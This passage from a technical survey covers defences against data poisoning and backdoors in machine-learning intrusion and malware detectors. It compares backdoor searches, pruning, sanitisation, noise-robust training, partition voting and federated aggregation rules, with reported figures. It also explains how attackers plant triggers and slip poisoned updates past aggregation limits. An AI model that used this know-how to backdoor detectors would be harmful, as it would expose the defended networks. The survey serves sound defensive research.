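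Spelter and colleagues edited feature values in the dataset and do not report producing the triggers in real traffic, where some of them would be impossible. For example, a flow of 100 packets that lasts two seconds has a rate of 50 packets per second, so an attacker cannot change the duration without changing the rate or the packet count. Recalculating such fields from one another is an easy way to find directly edited records. It would not detect a trigger in traffic that the attacker actually sent, because those fields would agree.

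The same dependence limits the search, which tests combinations of values that no connection could have. The search may also miss a trigger that works only when several features change together. The study does not report rankings for its models with two trigger features.

### Examining what drives the detector's verdicts

A partial dependence plot can reveal an unexpected response to a feature. The program sets one feature to the same value in all *N* records and averages the model's predictions:

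PDPᵢ(w) = (1/N) Σ f(x with feature i set to w).

It repeats this for other values *w* and plots the results. Suppose the average probability of an attack is 0.30 for most amounts of TTL variation but falls to 0.03 at one small amount. Nothing in normal traffic explains such a dip, so an analyst should investigate it. Bachl and colleagues found a deep dip like this in the neural network they had backdoored.

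They also found a strong response to the average TTL, which was unexpected and unrelated to the backdoor. In both datasets, attack and benign traffic happened to have different TTL values, and the models had learned the difference. An attacker could exploit this difference much as they would a backdoor. The researchers recommend leaving out features that the detector does not need, which removes both problems.

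Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, examine all features together. Their method works on neural networks built from simple switching units, which are either off or pass their input on. For any single record, such a network behaves like an ordinary weighted sum. The contribution of feature *j* to the verdict on record *i* is

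φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼxᵢⱼ,

where *xᵢⱼ* is the feature's value and *βᵢⱼ* is its weight for that record. A positive total means "malicious". Suppose the other features of a hostile flow contribute +4, and its TTL contributes −6. The total is −2, and the detector classifies the flow as benign because of the TTL alone.

The program calculates these contributions for all records that the detector classifies as benign, then groups records with similar contributions. Poisoned records should form their own group because the same feature causes the detector to classify all of them as benign. The program then compares each group with the largest one and lists the features whose average contributions differ most.

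In one experiment, the attacker planted a trigger, an unusual TTL value, in 1% of a dataset of about 1.9 million flows, and could also change labels from malicious to benign. The program produced two groups, and the TTL was the feature that differed most between them. Of the 3,236 examined flows with the trigger value, 3,233 were in the smaller group. In a second experiment, where the trigger used two TTL features, the method identified both, but the groups were less distinct.

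The method does not need a clean dataset, but it does need data that contains the trigger, so it cannot help a company that has bought a model without its training data. The test was also fairly easy, because the main trigger value did not occur in the clean data. Counting TTL values would have exposed it if the defender had known which of the 121 features to check. Høyheim and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a harmless feature that the model relies on too much.

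### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

If retraining is too expensive or the training data is unavailable, the defender can try to repair the model. Pruning removes the parts of the model that clean data rarely activates, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. A decision tree puts each flow through a series of tests that ends at a leaf, which gives the verdict. Bachl and colleagues ran trusted flows through the trees in their random forests and removed the leaves that the fewest flows reached. Pruning worked best when they removed only leaves with a benign verdict and broke ties by first removing those reached after the fewest tests.

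The same idea failed on their neural network, where removing the units that clean traffic activated least did not remove the backdoor. Removing too many units reduced accuracy on clean data. Most units responded to both the trigger and ordinary traffic, so no separate group was responsible for the backdoor. Further training on clean data weakened it only slightly and took more computation than training a new model.

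Spelter and colleagues had better results with fine-pruning, which combines pruning with further training on clean data. They removed the units that responded most strongly to the trigger instead of the least-used units. The defender must identify the trigger first to do this, which may explain much of the difference.

Høyheim and colleagues make a smaller change, setting to zero only the connections through which the trigger feature influences the suspicious group's verdicts. This requires no retraining. The table compares the methods.

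| Method and test | Triggered attacks missed, before | Triggered attacks missed, after | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forest pruning, UNSW-NB15 | 100% | Near 0% | 99.0% | Above 99% |
| Forest pruning, CIC-IDS-2017 | 100% | About 30% | 99.7% | Not substantially lower |
| Fine-pruning, 0.002% poison | 79% | 1% | No figure | No figure |
| Fine-pruning, 0.005% poison | 100% | 26% | No figure | No figure |
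| Fine-pruning, 0.01% poison | 100% | 1% | No figure | No figure |
| Removing connections, one trigger feature | 94.8% | 9.1% | 99.29% | 99.30% |
| Removing connections, two trigger features | 100% | 9.5% | 99.37% | 99.51% |

Pruning left a backdoor in the forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 because 965 ordinary flows in that dataset also had a varying TTL, so clean traffic reached some of the same leaves as the backdoor. On UNSW-NB15, accuracy is a weak measure because only about 3.4% of flows were attacks, judging by the reported precision and recall. Even so, an accuracy above 99% means that the pruned forest caught at least about 70% of the attacks.

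Bachl and colleagues recommend that suppliers deliver each forest with a validation set that buyers can use to prune it. Pruning worked on UNSW-NB15 even when they used only 1% of their validation data. But a supplier who planted a backdoor could also put the trigger in the validation set, which would protect the backdoor's leaves from pruning. A buyer should use independently checked data instead.

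Spelter and colleagues say that fine-pruning preserved normal performance but give no figures. The 26% result came at the lowest rate where the backdoor had worked every time, and they call it an anomaly. They do not mention repeated runs, so the result could also be due to chance. They also propose removing poisoned records and retraining, but report no results for that.

The remaining miss rate in Høyheim and colleagues' test is close to the detector's normal rate, which was about 9% for attacks without a trigger. However, every percentage reported for malicious flows corresponds to a whole number out of 231, which suggests that the test contained only 231 of them. The researchers also planted the backdoor themselves and used a single simulated dataset.

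Other repair methods need clean data for retraining. Selective Amnesia first trains the model on random labels until it can no longer perform its normal task or respond to the backdoor, then retrains it for the normal task on clean records. Severi and colleagues tested it on the neural network for CTU-13. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough, while 5% reduced the attack success rate from about 0.65 to 0.30. Even 10%, which would mean checking 100,000 records in a training set of a million, did not stop the attack entirely. *PBP* (2024), which repairs malware classifiers, also relies on a small set of clean data.

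### Finding the group of records that teaches the backdoor

Cleaning the training data works for any type of model. Severi and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this without a trusted reference set. Their method uses two weaknesses of the clean-label attack. The attacker can place poison only among records that the defender labels benign, and the trigger has to use features that matter to the detector.

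1. Rank the features with a simple decision tree and keep the most important ones. The researchers kept 4 of 1,152 features for network traffic and 16 of 2,351 for Windows programs.
2. Group the benign records by these features alone. Poisoned records should end up in a few small groups because they share the trigger's values.
3. Assume that the largest group is clean, and train a model on it together with all malicious records.
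4. Measure the model's average loss on each remaining group. Add the 5% of groups with the lowest loss to the clean set and retrain.
5. Repeat until the clean set contains 80% of the groups, then discard or alter the rest.

Groups with poison should have a high loss because their trigger features resemble malicious traffic. The gradual procedure also saves time because it takes only about 16 rounds. The researchers sometimes found more than 1,000 groups, and training a separate model for each would take far longer.

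The program alters a suspicious record by replacing the values of its most important features with values from the clean set, so the rest of the record can still be used for training. The table shows results for both treatments with gradient-boosting models.

| Data and treatment | Poisoning rate | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | F1 on clean data, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
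| Botnet traffic, discard | 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 85.93% |
| Botnet traffic, discard | 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 95.43% |
| Botnet traffic, discard | 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 96.50% |
| Botnet traffic, alter | 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 90.61% |
| Botnet traffic, alter | 1% | 88.45% | 9.75% | 93.37% |
| Windows programs, discard | 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 98.16% |
| Windows programs, discard | 4% | 98.67% | 6.22% | 98.20% |
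| Windows programs, alter | 2% | 59.42% | 68.18% | 98.34% |

Discarding the groups stopped nearly all attacks on the botnet detector. It lowered the detector's F1 by anywhere from almost nothing to about ten percentage points, compared with 95.9% before any poisoning in the 2023 study. Altering records was unreliable on Windows programs. It lowered the attack success rate from 34.27% to 25.13% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but raised it slightly at 0.5% and by almost nine percentage points at 2%.

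The neural network did much worse. After the defender discarded the suspicious groups, the network's F1 on clean traffic was 46% to 65%, compared with 92.7% in the 2023 study. At a poisoning rate of 1%, its false-alarm rate was 1.30%, while gradient boosting's was 0.04%. On 100,000 benign records a day, those rates would produce 1,300 and 40 false alarms. The clean set also still contained 11% to 32% of the poison. The paper's claim that the defence preserves good performance therefore holds for the gradient-boosting models but not for the neural network.

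The generated trigger was also harder to remove. In the gradient-boosting tests, 31% to 65% of its poisoned records remained in the clean set. The researchers then tried a more selective rule, which discards only groups whose loss falls unusually sharply once the model trains on them. This rule kept F1 above 96%, but the generated trigger still succeeded in 36% to 46% of attacks. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack was slightly more successful with this defence than without it.

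An attacker who knows about the method could mix important and unimportant features in the trigger. Severi and colleagues did not test this, but they expect it would make the poisoned records less likely to form a group, but also weaken the backdoor.

Other researchers look for records on which several models disagree. Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, used Nested Training, which trains models on different subsets of the data. The method finds poisoned records by making small random changes to records' features, because these changes affect the verdict more for poisoned records than for clean ones. On the EMBER collection of Windows programs, it raised the share of malware containing the backdoor trigger that the detector recognised from 3.42% to 93.2%.

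That improvement is weak evidence that Nested Training removes backdoors. In one reported case, even a detector trained on clean data recognised only 3.57% of the same kind of triggered malware, and Nested Training raised that figure to 93.2% as well. The trigger was apparently enough to disguise the malware without any poisoning.

Reports differ on the drawbacks of this approach. In *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (2022), Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues removed training records according to how much the models disagreed and found only a very small loss of performance. Severi and colleagues say Nested Training is expensive and makes the detector less accurate.

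### Confirming a suspected trigger

A search produces a candidate trigger, which could be a backdoor, an accidental pattern in the dataset or a general weakness to evasion. The defender can test it on attacks that the detector normally recognises, taken from a trusted reference set. The defender should add the trigger by replaying each attack with altered traffic, since editing the feature values could create flows that cannot exist. The defender then gives the same flows to a reference model trained only on trusted data.

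If the suspect detector misses 90 of 100 triggered attacks and the reference model misses 12, the detector probably learned to accept the trigger from its training data. If the reference model misses 85 instead, cleaning the training data will achieve little, and the defender needs different features or a detector that is harder to evade.

If the model learned the pattern from the training data, the defender can search the data for every record that contains it and trace those records to their sources. A pattern that occurs in all traffic from one test laboratory is probably an accident of how the laboratory recorded it. Otherwise, the defender can look for the same signs that help distinguish accidental labelling errors from planted ones, such as their timing and source.

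A detector may still contain a backdoor even if a search finds nothing. Høyheim and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors, and the methods tested on security data all depend on assumptions about the trigger. Spelter and colleagues' search relies on a single feature having a strong effect, while the grouping methods rely on many poisoned records resembling one another. An attacker who spreads a weak trigger over many features could violate both assumptions.

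## Training so that a few bad records matter less

Filters and backdoor searches can miss poisoned records, so a defender may also want to limit how much any one record can change the detector. ANTIDOTE did this for an anomaly detector by limiting the influence of extreme values, and networks that train a detector jointly can do it by using a robust average of their updates. For supervised classifiers, the main options are to use training methods that tolerate wrong labels or to have many models vote.

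### Bagging

Bagging trains many models, each on a random sample of the training records, and combines their votes. Random forests do this with decision trees. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a 2011 proposal by Biggio and colleagues to use bagging against poisoning.

The protection depends on the size of the samples. In the standard version, each sample is as large as the training set and can include the same record more than once, so any given record appears in about 63% of the samples. If 50 of 100,000 flows are poisoned, each model trains on an average of 50 poisoned flows, counting repeats, and almost no model avoids them all.

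Smaller samples dilute the poison much more. If each model draws only 1,000 flows, the chance that it draws no poison is

(1 − 50/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

Most models then train on samples with no poisoned flows, so the vote should hold even if one poisoned flow is enough to corrupt a model. If corrupting a model takes three, only about 1.4% of the models are affected. But if the attacker plants 1,000 poisoned flows, the average sample contains ten, and almost every model trains on some.

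Small samples also tend to leave out rare attacks. If the training set has 30 flows from one attack, about 74% of the samples contain none of them, so most models never learn to recognise that attack.

### Training schemes that tolerate wrong labels

Ordinary training gives a lot of weight to records whose labels disagree with the model's predictions. The usual loss, −ln *p*, grows without limit as *p*, the probability the model assigns to the record's label, approaches zero. The loss 1 − *p* never exceeds 1, so a single wrong label has less influence.

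This loss also has a useful property when labels are wrong at random. Suppose a detector has two classes, every label has the same chance η of being flipped, and the model gives the true class a probability of *q*. The expected loss is

(1 − η)(1 − q) + ηq = η + (1 − 2η)(1 − q).

With 10% of labels flipped, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.8(1 − *q*). The errors add a constant and scale down the rest, so the rule with the lowest expected loss is the same as for clean labels. This holds as long as the probability of a flipped label, η, is below one half and equal for all records. However, networks trained with such a loss often fail to learn the data well enough, so some methods combine it with the usual loss.

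Other schemes rely on different assumptions.

| Approach | What training does | What it assumes about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | Limits the loss from any one record | Every record is equally likely to be mislabelled, and any wrong class is equally likely |
| Noise matrix | Adjusts for the rate at which each class is mislabelled | Errors depend only on the class, and the defender can estimate the rates |
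| Record selection | Drops or down-weights records with a high loss | Correct labels produce lower losses, even in rare classes |
| Label correction | Blends the given label with the model's own prediction | Where the two differ, the model is often right |
| Early-learning penalty | Keeps the model close to what it learned early in training | The model learns correct labels before wrong ones |

A noise matrix is useful when a known fault causes the label errors. Suppose an address list misses 30% of hostile flows but never lists a benign one. A flow that is 80% likely to be hostile should carry a malicious label 56% of the time. Training compares the labels with 56% instead of 80%, so the model can keep its correct estimate of 80%. The defender could estimate the 30% miss rate from an audit sample.

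### MORSE and other malware classifiers

These schemes were developed largely on images and text, and they do less well on malware. *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them on two collections of malware families. For the Windows collection, at least three experienced analysts had checked each sample. The researchers replaced some labels with wrong ones that antivirus vendors had given the same files, which made 13.88% of the training labels wrong. The Android labels came from one vendor, and 47.5% of them disagreed with the majority of vendors. This is a less certain estimate of how many labels were wrong, because the majority may be wrong too.

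The table shows the plain network and three of the eight schemes. Locky had 57 training files and Dnotua had 36, and more than half of the labels in each were wrong.

| Training method | Accuracy, Windows | Recall, Locky | Accuracy, Android | Recall, Dnotua |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain network | 93.08% | 44.33% | 73.00% | 2.67% |
| Coteaching+ (record selection) | 87.39% | 2.00% | 72.73% | 0% |
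| Mentormix (record selection) | 92.34% | 41.17% | 75.52% | 3.75% |
| Bootstrap (label correction) | 92.92% | 46.33% | 72.24% | 0.33% |

None of the eight schemes was more accurate than the plain network on Windows. Mentormix was more accurate on Android, although the paper claims more broadly that no existing method outperformed plain training. Coteaching+ reduced recall on Locky to almost zero, probably because correct records from a rare family have a high loss, as bad records do.

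Wu and colleagues therefore developed MORSE, which keeps the labels that are probably correct and treats the other records as unlabelled. The network classifies a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled record. If the prediction is confident, the network is trained to predict the same label for a more heavily altered copy. According to *MalMixer* (2024), the light alteration replaces 10% of the features and the heavy one 20%. MORSE also gives rare families more weight. Wu and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed the existing schemes, even when more than half of the labels in some families were wrong.

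The network can also be confidently wrong about unlabelled records, especially in rare families, because common families dominate its training. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) address this in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* with RoMaC, which gives predictions about unlabelled records only a tenth of the usual weight for rare families. It also averages six networks that weight rare families differently. The researchers used 11,455 Android samples from 74 families and disguised the code of some, which causes antivirus engines to name the wrong family. They estimate that disguising 70% of the samples made about half of the labels wrong.

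| Samples disguised | Macro-F1, plain network | Macro-F1, RoMaC | Rare families, plain network | Rare families, RoMaC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.658 | 0.794 | 0.516 | 0.682 |
| 70% | 0.442 | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.488 |

RoMaC did better in both conditions, and its developers report gains of 6% to 20% over existing methods, including MORSE. But the disguised samples lowered RoMaC's macro-F1 by 0.266 and the plain network's by only 0.216, so much of RoMaC's advantage seems to come from handling rare families better. Its standard setting treats only 10% of the records as unlabelled, so if half of the labels are wrong, at least four-fifths of the wrong ones stay in use.

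### RAPIER and encrypted traffic

RAPIER, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, handles bad labels by mostly ignoring them. Qing, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Quality Training Data Only?*, assume that benign flows resemble one another while malicious flows are scattered. RAPIER corrects labels in four steps:

1. An autoencoder turns the packet lengths of each flow into 32 numbers, without using labels.
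2. A second model, trained on the flows labelled benign, estimates how densely flows are packed around each record. From the densest half of the training set, the program takes the half that lie closest together and labels them benign.
3. It labels an equal number of flows, those furthest from this group, malicious.
4. Seven classifiers trained on these two groups vote on the remaining flows.

RAPIER then generates artificial flows to represent new malware and trains the final detector on the corrected and artificial data. The experiments used 500 benign and 500 malicious flows for training, and ten benign flows for each malicious one for testing. The DNS data contained tunnels hidden in encrypted name lookups. The IDS data combined encrypted flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with other malware traffic. In the combined test, detectors trained on the IDS data also had to recognise the DNS tunnels.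 The table gives F1 scores with 30% of labels flipped at random.

| Detector | DNS | IDS | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FS-Net, a neural network | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| FS-Net with Co-teaching (record selection) | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ETA, a random forest | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| RAPIER | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With 45% of labels flipped, RAPIER still had F1 scores of 0.770, 0.776 and 0.855, while a detector that flagged every flow would score about 0.17. RAPIER also did well with more realistic errors, averaging between 0.797 and 0.867 when unfamiliar domains were labelled malicious and one whole type of malware was labelled benign. These averages cover all malware types together, so they do not show whether RAPIER still detected the mislabelled type.

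RAPIER trained on a security company's traffic flows from 2017 and reached an F1 of about 0.773 on later flows from the same company. Label correction left less than 4.3% of the labels wrong.

RAPIER suits small, balanced training sets with very poor labels. On the IDS dataset, about 15.8% of labels were still wrong after correction, whether 20% or 45% had been wrong before. RAPIER could therefore make labels worse for a defender who starts with only 5% wrong. It also labels at least a quarter of the training set malicious, so in a set of 10,000 flows with 200 attacks, it would mislabel at least 2,300 benign flows.

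RAPIER also produced many false alarms, flagging about 3% to 4% of benign flows on DNS, judging by the published precision and F1. It failed completely when Qing and colleagues replaced the packet lengths with CICFlowMeter statistics, so defenders who store only ordinary flow records cannot use it as it stands.

An attacker could also exploit the density assumption. Botnet software that contacts its controller in the same way thousands of times creates its own dense group of flows. If those flows are also labelled benign, RAPIER may treat them as its best examples of normal traffic.

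### Partition voting and its guarantee

Partition voting, which Levine and Feizi call Deep Partition Aggregation, makes no assumption about what poison looks like. It works in three steps:

1. Assign each training record to one of *k* parts by a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, such as a hash, a number computed from its contents.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each new flow to all the models and take the majority verdict.

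Adding or removing a record changes only one part of the training data, so it can change only one model's vote. In a two-class detector, each vote that switches to the losing side narrows the gap by two. Suppose 50 models vote 41 to 9 for "malicious". After 15 votes switch, the result is 26 to 24, and a sixteenth produces a tie. The verdict therefore withstands 15 poisoned records, or 16 if the defender counts ties as malicious.

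In general, if the winning class has *a* votes and the other has *b*, the verdict withstands

⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

added or removed records. Here *t* is 0 if ties go to the winning class and 1 if they do not, and the brackets mean rounding down. This is a worst case, in which one record is enough to corrupt a model.

The defender can calculate the limit even if the data is already poisoned. If the attacker added no more than 15 records, training without them would have produced the same verdict. That verdict may still be wrong, because the guarantee also applies to a 41 to 9 vote that classifies an attack as benign.

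Altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a limit of 15 changes covers only seven altered records. If the defender assigns records to parts by their features alone, a record with a flipped label stays in the same part and counts as one change.

The guarantee also requires the models to be trained completely separately. If the defender scales features by an average over the whole training set, one extreme record can affect every model. Each part of the data needs its own scaling and feature selection, and training must give the same result every time it runs on the same data.

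*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantees also cover backdoors if the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning. In Severi and colleagues' experiments, the generated trigger often fooled models even without poisoning. The 2023 paper also notes that bagging can provide guarantees, but only with a stated probability, because its samples are random.

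### How one burst of traffic can exhaust the guarantee

With five parts, even a unanimous vote can withstand only two poisoned records, because three changed votes turn 5–0 into 2–3. A 4–1 vote can withstand one, and a 3–2 vote none. Yang and colleagues found that five-part voting lowered the average attack success rate only from 92.08% to 86.38% against the 100 poisoned files per target in Bi-Iocane. A guarantee against 100 poisoned records would require at least 200 models that all agree.

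Network traffic makes the problem worse because a single event can create many records. A scan of 1,000 ports produces 1,000 flows, which a hash would spread over all 50 parts of the training data. If those flows are mislabeled, every model can learn the error, and a guarantee that holds for up to 15 bad records gives no protection.

The defender can instead assign flows to parts by the machine that sent them. All 1,000 flows then go into one part and can change only one vote, so the limit of 15 applies to machines. An attacker with 16 machines, or one who can forge source addresses, can still exceed it. This rule can also weaken detection, because if all examples of a real attack come from one machine, only one of the 50 models learns it. Features that count recent connections also need care, since traffic from one machine can change the records of others.

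### Costs

Each model in partition voting trains on less data, so it is less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured the loss on images. The last column shows how many records could be added or removed with the method still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Number of models | Records per model | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, vote | Records withstood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
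| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Road signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more models improved the guarantee only for the digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. For photographs and road signs, the models became so inaccurate that they disagreed more often, which weakened the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is close to the best possible defence if its models need as little data as possible. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture, but it supports using simple models here. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*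 (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each record in several models.

Splitting the training data among many models does the most harm to the detection of rare attacks. Li and colleagues' KDDCUP99 training set has only 32 examples of administrator-rights attacks. If these were spread at random over 50 parts, with one model trained on each part, about 52% of the models would be trained without any. Those models would probably vote "benign" on such attacks, so the detector could miss them even without any poisoning.

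Training 50 models on a fiftieth of the data each takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it, plus some overhead. Bagging with 50 full-size samples takes about 50 times as much. Either way, the detector must run 50 models on each new flow. RoMaC needs six networks. A robust loss adds almost no computation. RAPIER took about 70 minutes to train with a training size of 500, and nearly all of that time went to the autoencoder.

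### Why tolerating random errors is not enough

Random errors are spread out, so correct labels usually outnumber them among similar records. Suppose a million training flows include 500 from one botnet. If random errors flip 10% of all labels, 100,000 are wrong, but about 450 of the botnet's flows keep the right label. An attacker who flips 400 of the botnet's labels changes only 0.04% of the training set's labels but leaves 80% of the botnet's flows labelled benign.

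In the formula for the robust loss, η is 0.8 for the botnet's flows, so the factor 1 − 2η is −0.6, and training lowers the loss by making the model less likely to recognise the botnet. Record selection and label correction fail for a similar reason, because the correctly labelled botnet flows are the ones that look like mistakes. High accuracy with 10% or even 45% random errors is therefore no evidence that a detector can withstand 400 errors chosen by an attacker.

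A guarantee against errors an attacker chooses does not ensure that a detector tolerates accidental ones either. Partition voting with 50 models can guarantee a verdict against at most 25 added or removed records, whether the cause is an attack or an accident. A training set of 100,000 flows with 1% accidental errors has 1,000 wrong labels, which is too many for the guarantee to cover, although the vote may well still give the right verdict.

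A defender can compare the effects of random and concentrated label errors using two copies of a training set with trusted labels. They flip labels at random in one copy and flip the same number within a single attack type in the other, then retrain the detector on each copy and compare recall for that attack type.

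## Screening updates when several networks train one detector

The methods described so far need access to the training records. Organisations that want to train a detector together may be unwilling to share theirs, because traffic records reveal what their users and machines do. Federated learning lets them train a shared detector while each site keeps its own records, but it also prevents the partners from checking one another's data.

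### How the sites train together

1. A coordinator sends the current model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model further on its own traffic.
3. Each site sends back an update, which lists the changes to the model's parameters.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, usually giving more weight to sites with more records, and applies the result to the shared model. The process then repeats.

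Federated training can improve detection considerably. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten oilfield sites with Edge-IIoTset, a public collection of traffic from industrial devices. A detector trained at one site had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over all classes) of 0.536. The federated detector reached 0.706, close to the 0.716 of a detector trained on all the data in one place. At one site, recall for password attacks rose from 0.38 to 0.61.

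The coordinator receives only parameter changes, 2,319 numbers per site in this experiment, so it cannot audit labels, look for duplicates or trace a suspicious flow to its source. A site can poison its records before training, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers.

### Attacks through sites and through devices

An attacker can poison an honest site's update by taking over a device on its network. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, studied home routers that jointly train an anomaly detector for each type of device. The attacker made infected devices send small amounts of malware traffic among their normal traffic. The routers treated all of this traffic as normal and trained on it.

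The researchers used traffic from 46 devices and from Mirai, malware that infects connected devices. In one experiment, 100 simulated homes each had about 3,000 packets from a Netatmo device. In 20 of these homes, the attacker added malware traffic equal to 35% of the normal traffic, so malware made up about 6.5% of all the training traffic. The shared detector then accepted all the malware traffic as normal while still classifying all the normal traffic correctly. The attack was not fully successful when it affected 5% of the homes or fewer.

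Each type of device has its own detector, so one security flaw in a popular camera could give an attacker access to many of the homes that train that camera's detector. Counting compromised routers would greatly underestimate this risk.

Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested attackers who control whole sites but follow the normal training procedure. Between 10 and 500 sites, each with 82 records from UNSW-NB15, trained a detector with plain averaging and no defence, and the malicious sites planted a backdoor in it. Each result is an average of 100 runs.

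| Share of malicious sites | Success with 20 sites | Success with 500 sites |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 62.93% | 65.03% |
| 20% | 96.06% | 99.97% |

When 30% or more of the sites were malicious, the attack's success rate was always above 99%. The share of malicious sites mattered much more than their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for poisoned documents in language-model training. Two malicious sites out of 20, with at most 164 poisoned records, did about as well as 50 out of 500, with up to 4,100. This is probably because averaging reduces each site's influence as more sites join.

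Merzouk also varied the number and choice of features in the trigger. With one malicious site out of ten, the success rate ranged from 17% to almost 100%, depending on the feature. Poisoning did not account for all of this, since the strongest trigger, a value of the connection-state field, made over 64% of attacks look benign even to an unpoisoned detector. Merzouk warns that changing this field could stop the attack from working in real traffic.

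Less influential features were effective when combined. The backdoor's success rate was 38% with one such feature and 99% with six. In these tests, the success rate fell during the first 20 rounds of training and later rose again, so a coordinator who tested for the backdoor only at round 20 would have underestimated it.

Label flipping did much less harm. When two of Aljumaily and colleagues' ten sites gave every record a wrong label, the macro-F1 under plain averaging fell by only 0.033. In *BRFID* (2026), three sites contributed decision trees to a shared forest trained on CICIDS2017. One site flipped 60% of its labels, but the shared forest remained stable because the other two supplied most of the trees. The malicious site's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, and the paper suggests treating such a drop as a warning sign. A coordinator could check for such drops by testing each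 site's trees on a trusted reference set, but the evidence comes from a single simulation.

### What the coordinator can do with the updates

Suppose five sites each propose a change to one parameter. Four honest sites propose 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the fifth, an attacker, proposes 5.00. The average of all five is 1.084, about ten times the honest sites' average of 0.105. The attacker could raise the overall average further by proposing a larger number.

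The coordinator has several ways to prevent this:

- A size limit shrinks large updates. The size of an update *u* is ‖u‖ = √(Σuⱼ²), where *uⱼ* is the change to parameter *j*. If the size exceeds a maximum *C*, the coordinator multiplies every change by C/‖u‖. Some systems reject the update instead.
- The median takes the middle value for each parameter.
- A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter, then averages the rest.
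- Multi-Krum discards whole updates that lie far from the others. With *n* sites and an assumed *m* attackers, it adds up each update's distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours. It then averages the updates with the lowest totals. The original method, Krum, keeps only one update, and *FedGreed* (2025) notes that keeping several makes training more stable.

These defences work well against an extreme value. In a second example, the honest sites' proposals vary more (0.02, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.18), and the attacker proposes 0.17. The table shows the combined change in each case.

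| Rule | Attacker proposes 5.00 | Attacker proposes 0.17 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of honest sites only | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| Plain average | 1.084 | 0.114 |
| Size limit of 0.20, then average | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Median | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.110 | 0.123 |
| Multi-Krum, dropping one site | 0.105 | 0.138 |

In the second case, the size limit makes no difference, and the other three defences move the result further from the honest average than plain averaging does. Multi-Krum does worst because it discards the honest value of 0.02, which has the highest total distance, 0.16. It keeps the attacker's value, which is close to two honest ones and has the lowest total distance, 0.06. Other numbers would give a different ranking, but none of these rules can detect a poisoned value that looks normal. An attacker can make small shifts like this in many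 parameters and repeat them every round.

The coordinator also has to guess how many attackers there are. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that Krum and the trimmed mean both need this number. If the coordinator uses a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end and two sites attack together, one extreme value remains in the average.

### How the defences perform

Aljumaily and colleagues compared several rules over ten runs. In one attack, two of the ten sites reversed the direction of their updates and made them four times as large. In another, three sites sent harmful updates just below the size limit. The table gives macro-F1 for these tests and, in the last column, the success rate of a backdoor planted by two sites.

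| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Updates just below the limit | Backdoor success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Rejecting large updates | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.039 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |
| PVBRF-ID | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.571 | 100% |
| PVBRF-ID, with accepted updates shrunk | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.641 | 99% |

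PVBRF-ID, the researchers' own method, checks each update's size and whether its direction roughly matches that of a reference update. The coordinator computes the reference from a trusted set of 1,500 flows.

Rejecting large updates failed because the limit was loose. The limit was 3.5 times the size of the reference update, while a typical honest update early in training was 1.22 times that size. Updates from three attackers, each at 95% of the limit, had a combined size of about 10 times the reference, compared with at most about 8.5 times for updates from seven typical honest sites. A tighter limit would have reduced this advantage, but it would also have rejected more honest updates.

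Multi-Krum did best in that test, but the researchers had designed the attack against their own method. An attack tailored to multi-Krum might have done more damage.

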